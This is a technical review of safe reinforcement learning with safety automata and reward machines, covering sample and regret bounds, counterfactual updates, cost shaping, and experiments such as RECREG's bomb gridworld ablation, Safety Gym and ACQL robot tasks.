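For RECREG's model-based mode, Goodall and Belardinelli prove a bound in which the automaton's size does not appear. The shield's risk estimates are reliable once the agent has visited every pair of environment state and action a number of times of order

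(H\*/ε′)² |S| log( |A||S| / δ )

Here |S| is the number of environment states and |A| is the number of actions. H\* is the horizon within which every action that is too risky can be detected, ε′ is the tolerated error in the risk, and δ is the probability that the estimates fail. The proof first bounds how far the observed frequencies of next states can be from the true probabilities. These errors add up over the steps of a run, so each must be at most ε′/H\*, and halving an error takes four times as many visits. The automaton adds no error because its transitions are known.

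The table evaluates the explicit expression in the proof for a gridworld with 100 squares, four actions and five automaton states, where H\* = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The second learner keeps separate counts for each automaton state but is given the automaton's transitions. The third treats the product as 500 unrelated states.

| Learner | Visits per pair | Pairs | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|
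| Shared counts | 157 million | 400 | 63 billion |
| Separate counts, known automaton | 160 million | 2,000 | 320 billion |
| Unstructured product | 714 million | 2,000 | 1.4 trillion |

Sharing cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about 5 compared with the second learner and about 23 compared with the third. There are 5 automaton states, so the first factor is about the number of states and the second is close to its square. The factor is roughly squared for the third learner because it has five times as many pairs to visit and must consider five times as many possible next states for each pair.

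The totals are far too large to be a forecast, because they allow for an action that could lead to any of the 100 squares, whereas a real move usually has a few possible outcomes. The tolerance ε′ affects the totals even more than the automaton does. It must be below the threshold for a single step, so if a total risk of 5% is spread evenly over 100 steps, ε′ must be below 0.0005. That multiplies the required visits by at least 400.

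One step of the proof puts the error from the learned probabilities at ε′/2, which is too low, because a model that wrongly adds a risk of ε′/H\* at every step is off by almost ε′ in total. The shield's safety margin of ε′ still covers this error if the shield computes the risk exactly. If it estimates the risk from simulated runs, the estimate adds its own error, and the agent needs about four times as many visits. Counterfactual updates apply in the model-free mode, which has a convergence theorem but no result for how many visits are needed.

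The agent can get most of the saving without knowing the automaton in advance. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) studies an agent that sees the automaton's current state but has to learn its transitions. Its algorithm, QR-Max, counts environment transitions and automaton transitions separately. If m is the number of visits needed to estimate an environment transition reliably, and |Q| is the number of automaton states, the agent needs about |S||A|m + |S||Q| observations. One observation per automaton transition is enough because the automaton is deterministic. Learning the unstructured product takes |S||Q||A|m observations. In the same gridworld with m = 1,000, QR-Max needs about 400,500 observations, compared with 2,000,000 for the unstructured product.

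### Whether the horizon hides the automaton

The automaton can still affect RECREG's bound through H\*, which appears squared. Goodall and Belardinelli's rule of thumb sets H\* to the distance from the automaton's start state to its violation state. If a rule allows the robot a fixed number of wet crossings, the automaton has to count them, so this distance grows with the automaton's size. Raising the allowance from 1 to 19 increases the distance from 2 crossings to 20, so the required visits per pair rise a hundredfold.

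A short horizon can be enough even for a large automaton. Suppose 20 kinds of dirt are each forbidden in a different room, and the robot carries only the latest kind it touched. The automaton has 22 states, but the violation is at most two transitions from the start. The required horizon depends on how long a risky action can take to end in a violation. An unstructured learner has the same horizon, so the relative saving from sharing remains.

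The same qualification applies to a much earlier result. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, maximise the probability of satisfying a formula, with no separate reward. Their sample bound does not contain the automaton's size, even though the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. It does contain a horizon T, which must be long enough for the best policy's probability of success to come close to its eventual value, and they note that the formula may affect T. Such bounds can be cautious. In their eight-state example with a tolerance of 0.05, the learner stopped after 55,321 steps with an actual error of 0.00445.

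### Regret bounds for reward machines

Researchers who study reward machines measure learning by regret, the total reward an agent loses over T steps compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. If regret grows as √(KT) for some constant K, the average loss per step falls to ε after K/ε² steps. Dividing a regret bound by 5 therefore divides the number of samples needed by 25. All the bounds below are for rewards without a cost limit.

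The first came from *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2023). *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) restates its results and extends them to machines with random transitions. Let O be the number of environment states, A the number of actions and Q the number of machine states. The diameter D of the product is the average number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two product states that are hardest to connect. UCRL2, a standard algorithm that explores by assuming the best about what it has not yet learned, has regret of order DQO√(AT) on the product after T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The version that uses a deterministic machine's structure has regret of order DO√(AT) in the worst case.

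The factor of Q in regret corresponds to Q² in samples. For a second pair of algorithms, which account for how many next states each action can lead to, the gain is at least √Q in regret, or Q in samples. These are the two factors in the gridworld table. When the machine's transitions are random and unknown, the agent has to learn them too, but the samples needed to learn the environment and the machine add instead of multiplying.

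The diameter, like H\*, can implicitly depend on the machine's size. In an example by Bourel and colleagues, the machine's states form a ring and the agent needs ten steps on average to move the machine one position. With 20 machine states, the diameter is about 101 steps. Their bound for deterministic machines depends mostly on a narrower distance, the one between machine states that the agent could reach in one step from the same place. In this example, that distance is only about 21 steps.

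They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(DOAT), even if it knows the machine. The theorem requires D to be at least 6Q, so the hard cases become harder as the machine grows, even though Q does not appear in the formula.

These results are also hard to apply to a safety automaton, because Bourel and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any product state to any other. The carpet rule's violation state has no exit, so the diameter is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

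Episodes of fixed length avoid this problem because each one starts afresh. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2024) proves a regret bound of order √(HOAT) for a known machine, possibly with random transitions, where H is the episode length and Q appears only inside a logarithm. An algorithm that ignores the structure cannot guarantee better than √(HQOAT), so the saving in samples is again a factor of Q. This factor compares guarantees, and an algorithm that ignores the structure may do better on an actual product of an environment and a machine. The hardest unstructured problems are not such products, as Bourel and colleagues point out for their own setting.

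Lin and Zhang's bound takes its simple form only when T is at least H³O³A². With 100 squares (O), four actions (A) and episodes of 50 steps (H), that threshold is two trillion steps. In shorter runs, another term dominates, and Q appears in it only inside the logarithm.

### Adding a cost limit

A limited search found no sample or regret bound that combines an automaton's structure with the cost limit of a CMDP. Several papers have similar results. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (2020) analyses how many samples are needed to learn a policy for an ordinary CMDP that nearly achieves the best return and nearly meets the limits. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) bounds the samples needed to approach the highest probability of satisfying a formula and the lowest cost, which is a different problem from maximising reward under a limit. *Regret-Free Reinforcement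 Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) bounds how far an agent is from the best behaviour under a formula after finitely many episodes.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu et al., 2020) combines known structure with a constraint. In its model, the state has several components that transition independently given the current state and action. A safety automaton doesn't fit this model directly, because it reads the label of the next environment state. The constraint is also stricter than a CMDP's, since the agent must stay within its budget in every episode, not just on average.

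A combined bound nevertheless seems achievable for agents that learn a model. Lin and Zhang prove a lemma that limits how much errors in the learned environment can change a policy's expected return, for any reward that depends on history. The cost of breaking a safety rule is also a history-dependent signal, so the lemma applies to it too. If the learned model predicts both the return and the cost of every policy to within ε, the agent can choose the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is at most d + ε. The constrained-optimal policy meets this condition, so the chosen policy's true return is at most 2ε lower. Its true cost exceeds the limit d by at most 2ε.

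Lin and Zhang's exploration method collects enough data for such a model, and its sample bound does not contain Q. But the method ignores cost when it explores, so the agent may break the rule many times while gathering data. The sketch also does not cover a cost critic that learns by counterfactual updates while a multiplier changes.

### What sharing does not save

Larger automata require more computation, because each transition requires one update per automaton state, and each update may have to compare all the next actions. With several rules, the numbers of states in their automata multiply. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) keeps a separate Q-function for every combination of states of two constraint automata and a reward machine. With ten rules like the carpet rule, each with two states besides violation, there are 1,024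 combinations to update at every step.

A critic that learns the lowest reachable cost can treat the ten rules separately, which takes only 20 updates, but the safest action for one rule may then break another. A critic that evaluates the current policy cannot treat the rules separately if the policy's next action depends on all ten automata. Model-based methods avoid the repeated updates but have to plan on the whole product. In Fu and Topcu's method, planning time and memory grow with the automaton, although the number of samples does not.

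The extra updates also add no new evidence about the environment. If a move toward the mat slips onto the carpet 10% of the time, the observed frequency after 100 moves is typically off by about 3 percentage points. Every automaton state that forbids the carpet shares this error, so observing too few slips can make a shield too permissive in all of them. Making every entry accurate at the same time requires only slightly more samples, since the usual statistical argument adds only a term logarithmic in the number of automaton states.

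Sharing also does not reduce the number of episodes a cost needs to propagate back through the table. Suppose 30 forced moves lead to a wet crossing. In one-step Q-learning, where the robot updates each entry as it walks, the cost moves back by one entry per episode. The first entry stays at zero until the 30th episode, and with a learning rate of 0.5 its first nonzero value is less than a billionth of the cost. Sharing runs this process for all automaton states in parallel, but each state still needs the 30 episodes. Replaying stored transitions in reverse order, or planning with a learned model, would reduce that number.

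An environment state that the agent has never visited stays unknown in every automaton state. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) notes that μ_min is then zero and the sample bound becomes vacuous. Summing visits over the automaton states does not help, because the sum is also zero.

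## Experiments with exact tables and safety costs

Experiments with exact tables can test counterfactual updates and cost shaping without the approximation errors of neural networks. The most direct test is in the appendix of *RECREG*, where Goodall and Belardinelli removed counterfactual updates from two learners and also tried two kinds of cost shaping on each.

### The bomb gridworld and its rules

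The test used Colour Bomb Gridworld V2, a 15-by-15 grid with walls, bombs and coloured goals. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and on 10% of steps the environment replaces its choice with a random action. Reaching a goal earns 1 and sends the agent back to one of five start squares, so it can collect many rewards in a 250-step episode. The grid also has medic squares, where actions never fail, according to MASA's *Colour Bomb Grid World*.

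The grid has three safety rules. Property 1 forbids the agent from touching a bomb. Property 2 lets the agent move onto a bomb if it stays there for one more step. Property 3 requires an agent that touches a bomb to reach a medic square and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps.

The ablation's description has either the wrong rule or the wrong automaton size, so it is unclear which rule the ablation used. The description names Property 2 and an automaton with 22 states, but the paper's list of environments gives four states for Property 2 and 22 for Property 3. MASA's *LTL Safety Colour Bomb* agrees with the list, since it counts states from 0 and numbers the violation state 3 for Property 2 and 21 for Property 3.

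The size of the automaton affects how much sharing updates across its states can help. With 225 squares, 22 automaton states and 5 actions, the table has 24,750 entries. The learners reduce their exploration over 250,000 steps, which would give each entry about 10 visits if they were spread evenly. With counterfactual updates, each visit to one of the 1,125 square-action pairs updates the entries for all 22 automaton states, so each entry would get about 222 updates. At a learning rate of 0.1, ten updates toward a fixed target leave 35% of the initial error, and 222 leave practically none. With four automaton states, ordinary Q-learning would already make about 56 visits per entry and leave only 0.3% of the error. In practice, visits are uneven and targets move, but the benefit should still be much larger for the 22-state automaton.

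### What the ablation found

The two learners were the model-free mode of RECREG and Q-learning with a fixed penalty, which was 10 per unit of cost on this grid. The table summarises how Goodall and Belardinelli describe the results.

| Variant | Model-free RECREG | Q-learning with a fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactual updates | Slow convergence, low safety probability | Slow convergence |
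| Value-iteration potential | Slightly unstable, suboptimal result | Collapse to the safest policy, with no reward |
| Shortest-path potential | More stable, optimal result | Safer, with a higher return |

The results are learning curves, without a table of final scores or steps saved. They are evidence of whether each change helps or hurts in one environment under one rule, but they do not support a general figure for the samples saved or a claim that the shortest-path potential is better for other automata. The description does not cover shaping without counterfactual updates, so it is unknown whether shaping could partly replace them.

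Goodall and Belardinelli attribute RECREG's low safety without counterfactual updates to slower convergence of the backup policy. The shield may have contributed too. They mention removing the updates from the task and backup policies but don't say whether they also removed them from the shield's finite-horizon critic. That critic has one table per step, with a horizon of 9 steps for Property 2 and 12 for Property 3, so it has far more entries to learn than either policy. If its estimates start at zero, the shield treats any action whose estimate hasn't been updated as safe.

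Counterfactual updates may also have helped for a reason unrelated to the number of automaton states. In MASA's example for Property 3, the episode continues after the violation, and the automaton stays in its violation state. An ordinary learner that breaks the rule at step 20 would then update only the entries for the violation state during the other 230 steps, which could waste most of the data early in training. With counterfactual updates, the same steps also improve the estimates for every other automaton state. Ending each episode at the violation would avoid the waste without synthetic samples, and an ablation that included this variant would show how much of the gain comes from sharing experience across automaton states.

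### Why a neutral potential changed the outcome

Potential-based shaping should leave the best policy unchanged, yet the value-iteration potential made both learners worse. Goodall and Belardinelli take the penalty learner's collapse as a sign that such methods are hard to tune, because subtle changes in the cost or the penalty can upset the balance between reward and safety. This is plausible as a general warning, but correct shaping lowers the cost of every policy by the same amount and so does not change that balance. Their explanation therefore needs an additional cause, such as shaping terms that failed to cancel or training that ended too early. It also does not explain the suboptimal result of RECREG, which does not subtract a penalty from its reward.

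One possible reason the charges fail to cancel is that MASA's code leaves out the final refund on the step into violation. For the four-state automaton of Property 2, the value-iteration potential is 9 in the state just before a violation, so a violation counts as 10 instead of 1, and a penalty of 10 acts like 100. The published shortest-path potential is 2 in the same state, so a violation counts as 3 and the same penalty acts like 30. The error is therefore larger for the potential that failed, but it is not known whether the ablation used this version of the code.

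However, even a penalty of 100 would not make a policy that earns no reward the best one. In the main benchmark, the model-based mode of RECREG earned 24.9 per episode under Property 2 and broke the rule in 3.3% of episodes. With 100 subtracted per violation, that policy would score about 21.6, against 0 for a policy that earns nothing. The penalty would have to exceed about 750 for the policy that earns nothing to score higher. The collapse therefore looks more like a failure to find a good policy than a correct response to a distorted cost. An inflated penalty could still have made that failure more likely, because an exploring agent breaks the rule often. Q-learning without any penalty broke it in every episode on this grid.

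Slow learning could produce the same collapse even if all the charges cancelled. Shaping is equivalent to giving the learner an initial guess, which for the penalty learner is minus the penalty times the potential. With MASA's value-iteration potential and the four-state automaton, the guess in the start state is −81. The correct value is about 10, since a good policy earns roughly 0.1 per step and γ is at most 0.99. At a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an error shared by all entries shrinks by 0.1% per update, so about 80% of it would remain after 222 updates.

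If the error were equal everywhere, it would not affect the choice of action. But estimates rise faster for actions the agent tries often, so those actions look better only because they were tried more. An agent that has learned to avoid bombs could then keep repeating a few safe moves without ever reaching a goal. The published shortest-path potential avoids this problem in the start state, where a careful agent spends most of its time, because the potential is zero there.

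For RECREG, the missing refund is an unlikely cause. Under the value-iteration potential, every state one transition away from a violation has the same value, 9. Each violation therefore has the same inflated cost, and multiplying all costs by ten does not change which actions are safest. A poor initial guess could still slow the backup policy.

The discount mismatch described earlier is another possible cause, if the code combines eventual discounting with a discounted shaping term. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 8.1, each step in the start state would lower the estimated cost by 0.081, and the backup policy would favour whichever actions the learner had updated most. With the shortest-path potential, this effect is zero in the start state. A worse backup policy makes the task policy's proposals look riskier, so the shield rejects more of them and the return falls. The task policy's reward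 does not include the shaped cost, which may be why RECREG lost only part of its return while the penalty learner lost all of it.

An exact calculation would distinguish between these explanations. The gridworld's transition probabilities are known, so dynamic programming could apply each learner's update rule without sampling and compute the best policy with and without shaping. If the shaped problem has a different best policy, the implementation breaks a condition of the shaping theorem. If both problems have the same best policy, the learner failed to find it.

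In the second case, a run with unshaped costs could start from the table that correct shaping implies. If the agent collapses again, the initial guess is the cause, and longer training or more exploration should help. Varying the penalty would be less informative, because lowering it from 10 to 1 changes two things at once. It makes the inflated cost of a violation ten times smaller, and it moves the initial guess from −81 to about −8, much closer to the correct value. Either change could then explain a recovery.

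### The main benchmark

Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG with other methods on nine combinations of environment and rule, each with ten random seeds. The baselines included Q-learning with a fixed penalty, PPO-Lagrangian, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and logically constrained reinforcement learning (LCRL), which assigns a fixed low value to a violation. The table gives the average return and then the safety probability, the share of episodes without a violation. The number after each environment is the required safety probability.

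| Environment | RECREG, model-free | RECREG, model-based | Fixed penalty | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | LCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming (0.96) | −21.7; 0.961 | −22.9; 0.985 | −22.3; 0.975 | −25.0; 0.990 | −23.2; 0.957 | −19.0; 0.438 |
| Bridge crossing (0.95) | 0.998; 0.998 | 0.997; 0.998 | 0.998; 0.998 | 0.000; 0.959 | 0.000; 0.982 | 0.303; 0.368 |
| Smaller bomb grid, Property 2 (0.95) | 0.935; 0.996 | 0.885; 0.993 | 0.996; 0.996 | 1.000; 0.945 | 1.000; 0.963 | 0.991; 0.945 |
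| Bomb grid V2, Property 3 (0.99) | 26.5; 0.979 | 23.2; 0.996 | 22.4; 0.947 | 19.1; 0.968 | 11.3; 0.974 | 17.1; 0.504 |
| Mini Pacman (0.99) | 0.912; 0.894 | 0.063; 0.984 | 0.925; 0.883 | 0.978; 0.891 | 0.485; 0.973 | 0.989; 0.396 |

In media streaming, the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty and receives a penalty of 1 each time it chooses the fast supply. In bridge crossing, it walks to a goal across a slippery grid with lava. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian met the safety requirement in bridge crossing by never reaching the goal. RECREG did much better, and Q-learning with a fixed penalty matched it. On the smaller bomb grid, CPO and Q-learning with a fixed penalty both met the requirement with a higher return than either version of RECREG.

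RECREG's advantage is clearest on the larger bomb grid under Property 3, whose automaton has 22 states. The model-based mode met the required safety probability of 0.99 and had a higher return than any baseline in the table. The model-free mode had the highest return, but its safety probability was 0.979, below the requirement.

Each version of RECREG met five of the nine safety requirements in the results tables, Q-learning with a fixed penalty met four, and LCRL met one. However, the list of environments gives the larger bomb grid a requirement of 0.975 instead of 0.99. Under the lower requirement, the model-free version of RECREG meets eight of the nine and the model-based version six, while Q-learning with a fixed penalty still meets four. Goodall and Belardinelli write that RECREG achieves the desired safety in almost all cases, but this fits the model-free results only under the lower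 requirement.

RECREG failed most clearly in Mini Pacman, a game with 8,124 states in which the agent has to collect a piece of food and avoid a ghost. The model-free mode broke the rule in 10.6% of episodes, when the limit was 1%. The model-based mode came close to meeting this limit but hardly ever collected the food.

The requirement was achievable, since the exact mode, which knows the transition probabilities, had a return of 0.995 and a safety probability of 0.997. The shortfall therefore comes from having to learn the risk. Goodall and Belardinelli similarly suggest that such deviations come from estimation and exploration in larger state spaces. Spreading a 1% allowance evenly over 100 steps gives each step only 0.01%. An action with an immediate risk of 0.1% is ten times over this limit, but it takes 1,000 attempts on average to go wrong for the first time, and until then the model-free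 table contains no evidence of the danger.

The exact mode had a higher return than ProbShield, which also knows the transition probabilities, on all four tasks where the two were compared. On the larger bomb grid under Property 3, the exact mode earned 26.3 with a safety probability of 0.997, while ProbShield earned 19.0 with 0.985. In media streaming, the exact mode earned −21.4 and ProbShield −26.0, but ProbShield was much safer, with a safety probability of 0.990 against the exact mode's 0.951.

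Part of ProbShield's lower return may come from its settings. The hyperparameters list a single risk bound of 0.01, but media streaming allows a risk of 0.04 and bridge crossing 0.05. If ProbShield used that bound everywhere, it faced a stricter limit in those two tasks. It also learned with PPO and a small neural network, while RECREG used tables.

The model-based results required much more computation. On a 15 by 15 grid, the model-free mode processed about 2,000 steps per second, so 250,000 steps take about two minutes. Estimating the risk from 10,000 simulated runs reduced the speed to about 60 steps per second, so the same number of steps takes more than an hour. Goodall and Belardinelli did not report how much time the counterfactual updates added.

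### What the benchmark can show about the shortcuts

All the Q-learning methods in the main benchmark used counterfactual updates, including RECREG, the fixed penalty and LCRL. According to MASA's *Q Learning*, the basic learner generates these updates whenever an automaton supplies the cost. The settings for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO have no option for counterfactual updates. The listed settings for the main benchmark don't mention shaping, so its results do not appear to test it.

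Counterfactual updates alone therefore cannot explain a difference between RECREG and another Q-learning method, because both had them. MASA's *Algorithms Overview* lists a different safety mechanism for each method, and these mechanisms matter a great deal. LCRL had the same counterfactual updates as RECREG but still broke Property 3 in about half of its episodes.

The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO includes a difference in counterfactual updates, but almost everything else differs too. Those methods learn on-policy, update the policy in another way and enforce a limit on average cost, and any of these differences could explain their poor result in bridge crossing. The bridge-crossing rule, like most in the benchmark, has an automaton with only one state besides violation, so sharing experience between automaton states could help only with steps taken after a violation.

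The benchmark's safety measure also favours mechanisms that can block actions. The scores come from the last 100 episodes of training, when some learners still explore by taking random actions, on 5% of steps by the end under the listed settings. RECREG's shield can block a dangerous random action, but a penalty learner has no such check. The safety gap may therefore shrink once exploration is switched off.

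To attribute an improvement to one component, an experiment would have to change only that component. It would test each learner with and without counterfactual updates under each of three shaping conditions: no shaping, value-iteration shaping and shortest-path shaping. All runs would use the same number of environment steps, and the experiment would record the number of steps and violations before each run reached the required safety. Repeating this with automata of different sizes would test the prediction that sharing helps more with larger automata.

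A search found no other tabular studies that compare learning a separate safety cost with and without counterfactual updates or cost shaping. The closest match is *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023), which adds counterfactual updates to tabular Q-learning by changing a few lines of the algorithm. Its automaton tracks a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), and the agent's reward depends on satisfying that formula. There is no separate safety cost to keep within a limit, so the experiments cannot show how the updates affect the trade-off between return and safety.

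## Experiments with neural networks and safety costs

An agent that receives camera images or dozens of sensor readings encounters too many states for a table, so a neural network has to estimate its costs. The three studies differ in whether and how they give the network the automaton state. Quint and colleagues add it as an input. Manganaris and colleagues use it to select one of several output layers. Goodall and Belardinelli leave it out and rely on a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. None of the three studies trains a neural cost critic on counterfactual samples, so their experiments can test cost shaping and the product of environment and automaton states, but not the sharing of transitions between automaton states.

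### The automaton state as an extra input

Quint and colleagues encode the automaton state as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the current state. Along with everything else, the network learns to compress this list to a few numbers (log₂ of the number of automaton states, rounded down), so a 12-state automaton takes three inputs. They noticed that agents did worse than the baseline at the very start of training, while the network was learning this encoding, and then quickly overtook it.

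The main test used PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves among hazards. The three tasks were reaching a goal area, pressing a series of buttons and pushing a box. Each task had two versions, and two robots, Point and Car, attempted both, for a total of 12 combinations. The limit on expected cost was 25. The baseline was PPO-Lagrangian without the automaton state as an input, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding it.

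The table gives five of the 12 results as fractions of what PPO obtained without any constraint. In each cell, the first number is the result with the automaton state and the second is the result without it.

| Task | Return | Cost in the last 25 episodes | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Push2 | 0.938; 0.670 | 0.173; 0.295 | 0.148; 0.258 |
| Car-Push2 | 0.256; 0.025 | 0.086; 0.115 | 0.124; 0.202 |
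| Point-Goal2 | 0.195; 0.021 | 0.083; 0.062 | 0.078; 0.155 |
| Point-Button2 | 0.251; 0.166 | 0.130; 0.255 | 0.141; 0.118 |
| Point-Push1 | 0.549; 0.692 | 0.042; 0.496 | 0.061; 0.543 |

The automaton state had its clearest effect on cost over all of training, which was lower in 11 of the 12 tasks and rose from 0.118 to 0.141 in the other, Point-Button2. Return was higher with the automaton state in seven tasks. Quint and colleagues count six tasks in which the automaton state was at least as good on both return and cost. That count matches the cost over all of training, but it would be four using the cost in the last 25 episodes. The baseline did not have both a higher return and a lower cost in any task, on either cost measure. The results have no error bars, so some of the small differences may be noise.

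When a task has a cost limit, a lower cost is not always an improvement. In Point-Push1, the agent with the automaton state ended at 0.042 of the unconstrained cost and the baseline at 0.496, but the agent's return was a fifth lower than the baseline's. If the baseline was exactly at the limit of 25, the agent's cost was about 2, and it was much more cautious than the constraint required. If the baseline was far above the limit, the lower return may have been necessary. The fractions alone are not enough to tell which was the case.

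The rule in these tasks, against touching hazards, also needs no memory. The automaton reads a ten-level version of a distance measurement that the network already receives, and Quint and colleagues attribute the gains to this structure. The experiment is good evidence that a simple, hand-designed input can reduce violations during training, but it does not test whether a network needs the automaton state for a rule such as the one about wet feet. Another baseline that received the ten-level measurement directly would have shown whether the automaton itself added anything.

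### Cost shaping under a fixed penalty

For cost shaping, Quint and colleagues plotted return against cost in Safety Gym at several penalty sizes. Agents with the automaton state did better than the baseline at every size. Cost shaping raised the return for a given cost only when the penalty was small, and the same was true for agents that combined shaping with the automaton state.

This may be because the potential depends on the expected time until the next violation. An agent under a large penalty seldom breaks the rule, so the expected time is long in most automaton states, the potential is close to zero, and shaping adds little.

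Quint and colleagues do not report moving the cost limit when they used shaping. A fixed penalty needs no such adjustment, because it has no limit and correct shaping changes every policy's score by the same amount. The PPO-Lagrangian comparison had a limit but tested the automaton state without shaping. If they had added shaping there, their potential of at most 1, with β = 1, would have moved the limit on discounted cost by at most 1, or 4% of 25.

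They also tested shaping in three Atari games with DQN. Some of the rules depended on the past, such as those against moving in the same direction four times in a row and dithering from side to side. Each agent trained for 10 million steps with one of five penalties, with or without shaping. For each of the eight combinations of game and rule, they reported the settings that produced the fewest violations.

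These settings included shaping in three of the eight combinations. If shaping had no effect, it would appear in the best settings about half the time, so this result does not support the claim that shaping helps. In one of the three, a rule about dodging bullets in Space Invaders, even the baseline had no violations. The settings with the highest reward also included shaping in three of the eight combinations, but only one of those was the same as before.

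The effect of the automaton state is hard to assess in the Atari experiments. The baseline's scores are identical under every rule in the same game, so it was evidently an ordinary DQN agent trained without a safety penalty. In Breakout, violations of the rule against repeated moves fell from 13.59 per 100 steps with the baseline to 0.45 with both the penalty and the automaton state, while the reward rose from 272 to 297. Either addition could be responsible. Testing an agent with the penalty but without the automaton state would have separated their effects.

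The experiments with a simulated half-cheetah robot allow one cleaner comparison, because some agents had the automaton state but no penalty. These agents had 80.6 violations per episode and a reward of 1,459, while the baseline had 82.8 violations and a reward of 1,555. The results were similar, as expected, because nothing in the reward depended on the rule. As the penalty grew, violations fell to 16.7 per episode, while the reward peaked at 2,524 with a medium penalty and dropped to 639 with the largest.

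### Blocking actions during training

Quint and colleagues also tried a simple shield in Atari. Before each move, the shield runs the automaton one step ahead and skips to the agent's next choice if the move would break the rule. The shield needs no cost critic, because under these rules the agent always has at least one safe move and can tell in advance which moves are unsafe.

There were no violations while the shield was on. Results varied when agents trained with the shield ran without it. In Breakout, the agent broke the rule against repeated moves only 0.09 times per 100 steps. In Space Invaders, it broke the same rule 14.62 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.88 for an agent trained without a shield. An agent that never executes a forbidden action gets no data about it, so its estimates for that action may be arbitrary. RECREG is meant to prevent this by updating the estimates for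 rejected actions toward zero.

### ACQL's goals and safety rules

ACQL's network has a separate output layer, or head, for each safety condition. For the carpet rule, it would have one head for "no carpet" and another for "no condition". The heads share their earlier layers, so what the network learns about the layout under one condition can help with the other. ACQL therefore shares some learning between automaton states even without counterfactual updates.

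Manganaris and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with three simulated robots: a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". The tasks had no physical obstacles, so a robot could learn about an unsafe region only from the rule. Each agent trained for 5 million steps with five random seeds, then ran 16 test episodes of 1,000 steps.

The first of the two baselines, CRM with reward shaping, uses counterfactual samples for rewards and ends the episode on a violation. The second, the Logical Options Framework (LOF), trains a separate policy for each goal, subtracts 1,000 from the reward at every unsafe step, and plans the order in which to use the policies. The table gives the percentage of successful test episodes, averaged over the three robots.

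| Task | ACQL | LOF | CRM with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 94.2 | 96.3 | 0.4 |
| Two goals in any order | 96.7 | 89.6 | 21.3 |
| One goal, always avoiding a region | 93.3 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| Avoiding a region until the first goal, then a second goal | 81.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Repeated loop between two goals, always avoiding a region | 74.2 | 0 | 0 |

CRM with reward shaping could rarely reach the goals even without a safety rule, so its failure on the other tasks is weak evidence about counterfactual samples or about ending episodes on a violation. The comparison with LOF is more informative, because LOF did about as well as ACQL until the tasks included an unsafe region. LOF had 5 million steps to train each goal's policy, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the gap. However, Manganaris and colleagues used only one size of penalty.

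The ACQL experiments left out standard safe reinforcement learning methods because these would need significant changes to handle such tasks. It is therefore unclear how much of ACQL's advantage comes from its critic and how much from having any explicit constraint. PPO-Lagrangian with an automaton state, which Quint and colleagues had already built, would have been a useful baseline, although it would also have needed a way to represent the goals.

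The best test of the product is the task in which a region becomes safe after the robot reaches the first goal, because the same location is forbidden in one automaton state and allowed in another. ACQL succeeded in 97.5% of episodes with the quadcopter and 87.5% with the ant, but only 60% with the point mass. Training was unreliable even with the point mass, the simplest robot, where the standard deviation of 54.8 points is exactly what five runs would produce if three always succeeded and two always failed.

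An episode fails if the robot enters the unsafe region or never reaches the goals, so the success rate combines safety and performance. The results do not include a separate violation rate.

ACQL's implementation also departs from its theory. The convergence proof requires the safety discount γc to approach 1, but Manganaris and colleagues found they had to cap it slightly below 1, at 0.98 in the listed settings. With margins of +1 and −1, the safety check would then miss a violation certain to happen 35 or more steps later. Their margins are graded, so the distance varies, but the critic can still miss distant violations in an episode of 1,000 steps.

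### Relabelling goals and relabelling automaton states

Two ablations tested parts of ACQL. The larger one covered all the tasks except the loop and removed hindsight experience replay. This method reuses failed attempts by replacing the intended goal with the place the robot reached and giving a reward for reaching it. Without it, the average success rate fell from 91.5% to 12.9%, and the average reward fell from 683 to 96.

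Goal relabelling and counterfactual updates both create synthetic data from real transitions, but relabelling changes the goal, while a counterfactual update changes the automaton state. Suppose a robot with dry feet heads for its charger, crosses the carpet and ends up in the kitchen. Goal relabelling stores this as a successful trip to the kitchen. A counterfactual update treats the carpet step as if the robot's feet had been wet, and records a violation. ACQL's relabelling leaves the automaton states and safety margins unchanged, so it cannot produce a violation that never happened. The ablation is therefore evidence about learning to reach goals, not about learning costs.

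ACQL could probably also use counterfactual updates. Its critics estimate the value of a given action, and the designer's program can compute the safety margin of an environment state under each automaton state, so one stored transition could train every head. In the task with the changing region, a robot that crossed the region after reaching the first goal would also learn that crossing it before reaching that goal was unsafe. Manganaris and colleagues did not try this.

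### Minimum safety against a sum of costs

The other ablation replaced ACQL's estimate of the smallest safety margin with a discounted sum of costs. On the tasks with safety rules, the success rate fell from 75.4% to 4.6% and the reward from 546 to 8. The 75.4% does not match the main results, where the two safety tasks without a loop average 87.5%. The ablation may have used different runs or tasks, but the drop in success is much too large for this discrepancy to matter.

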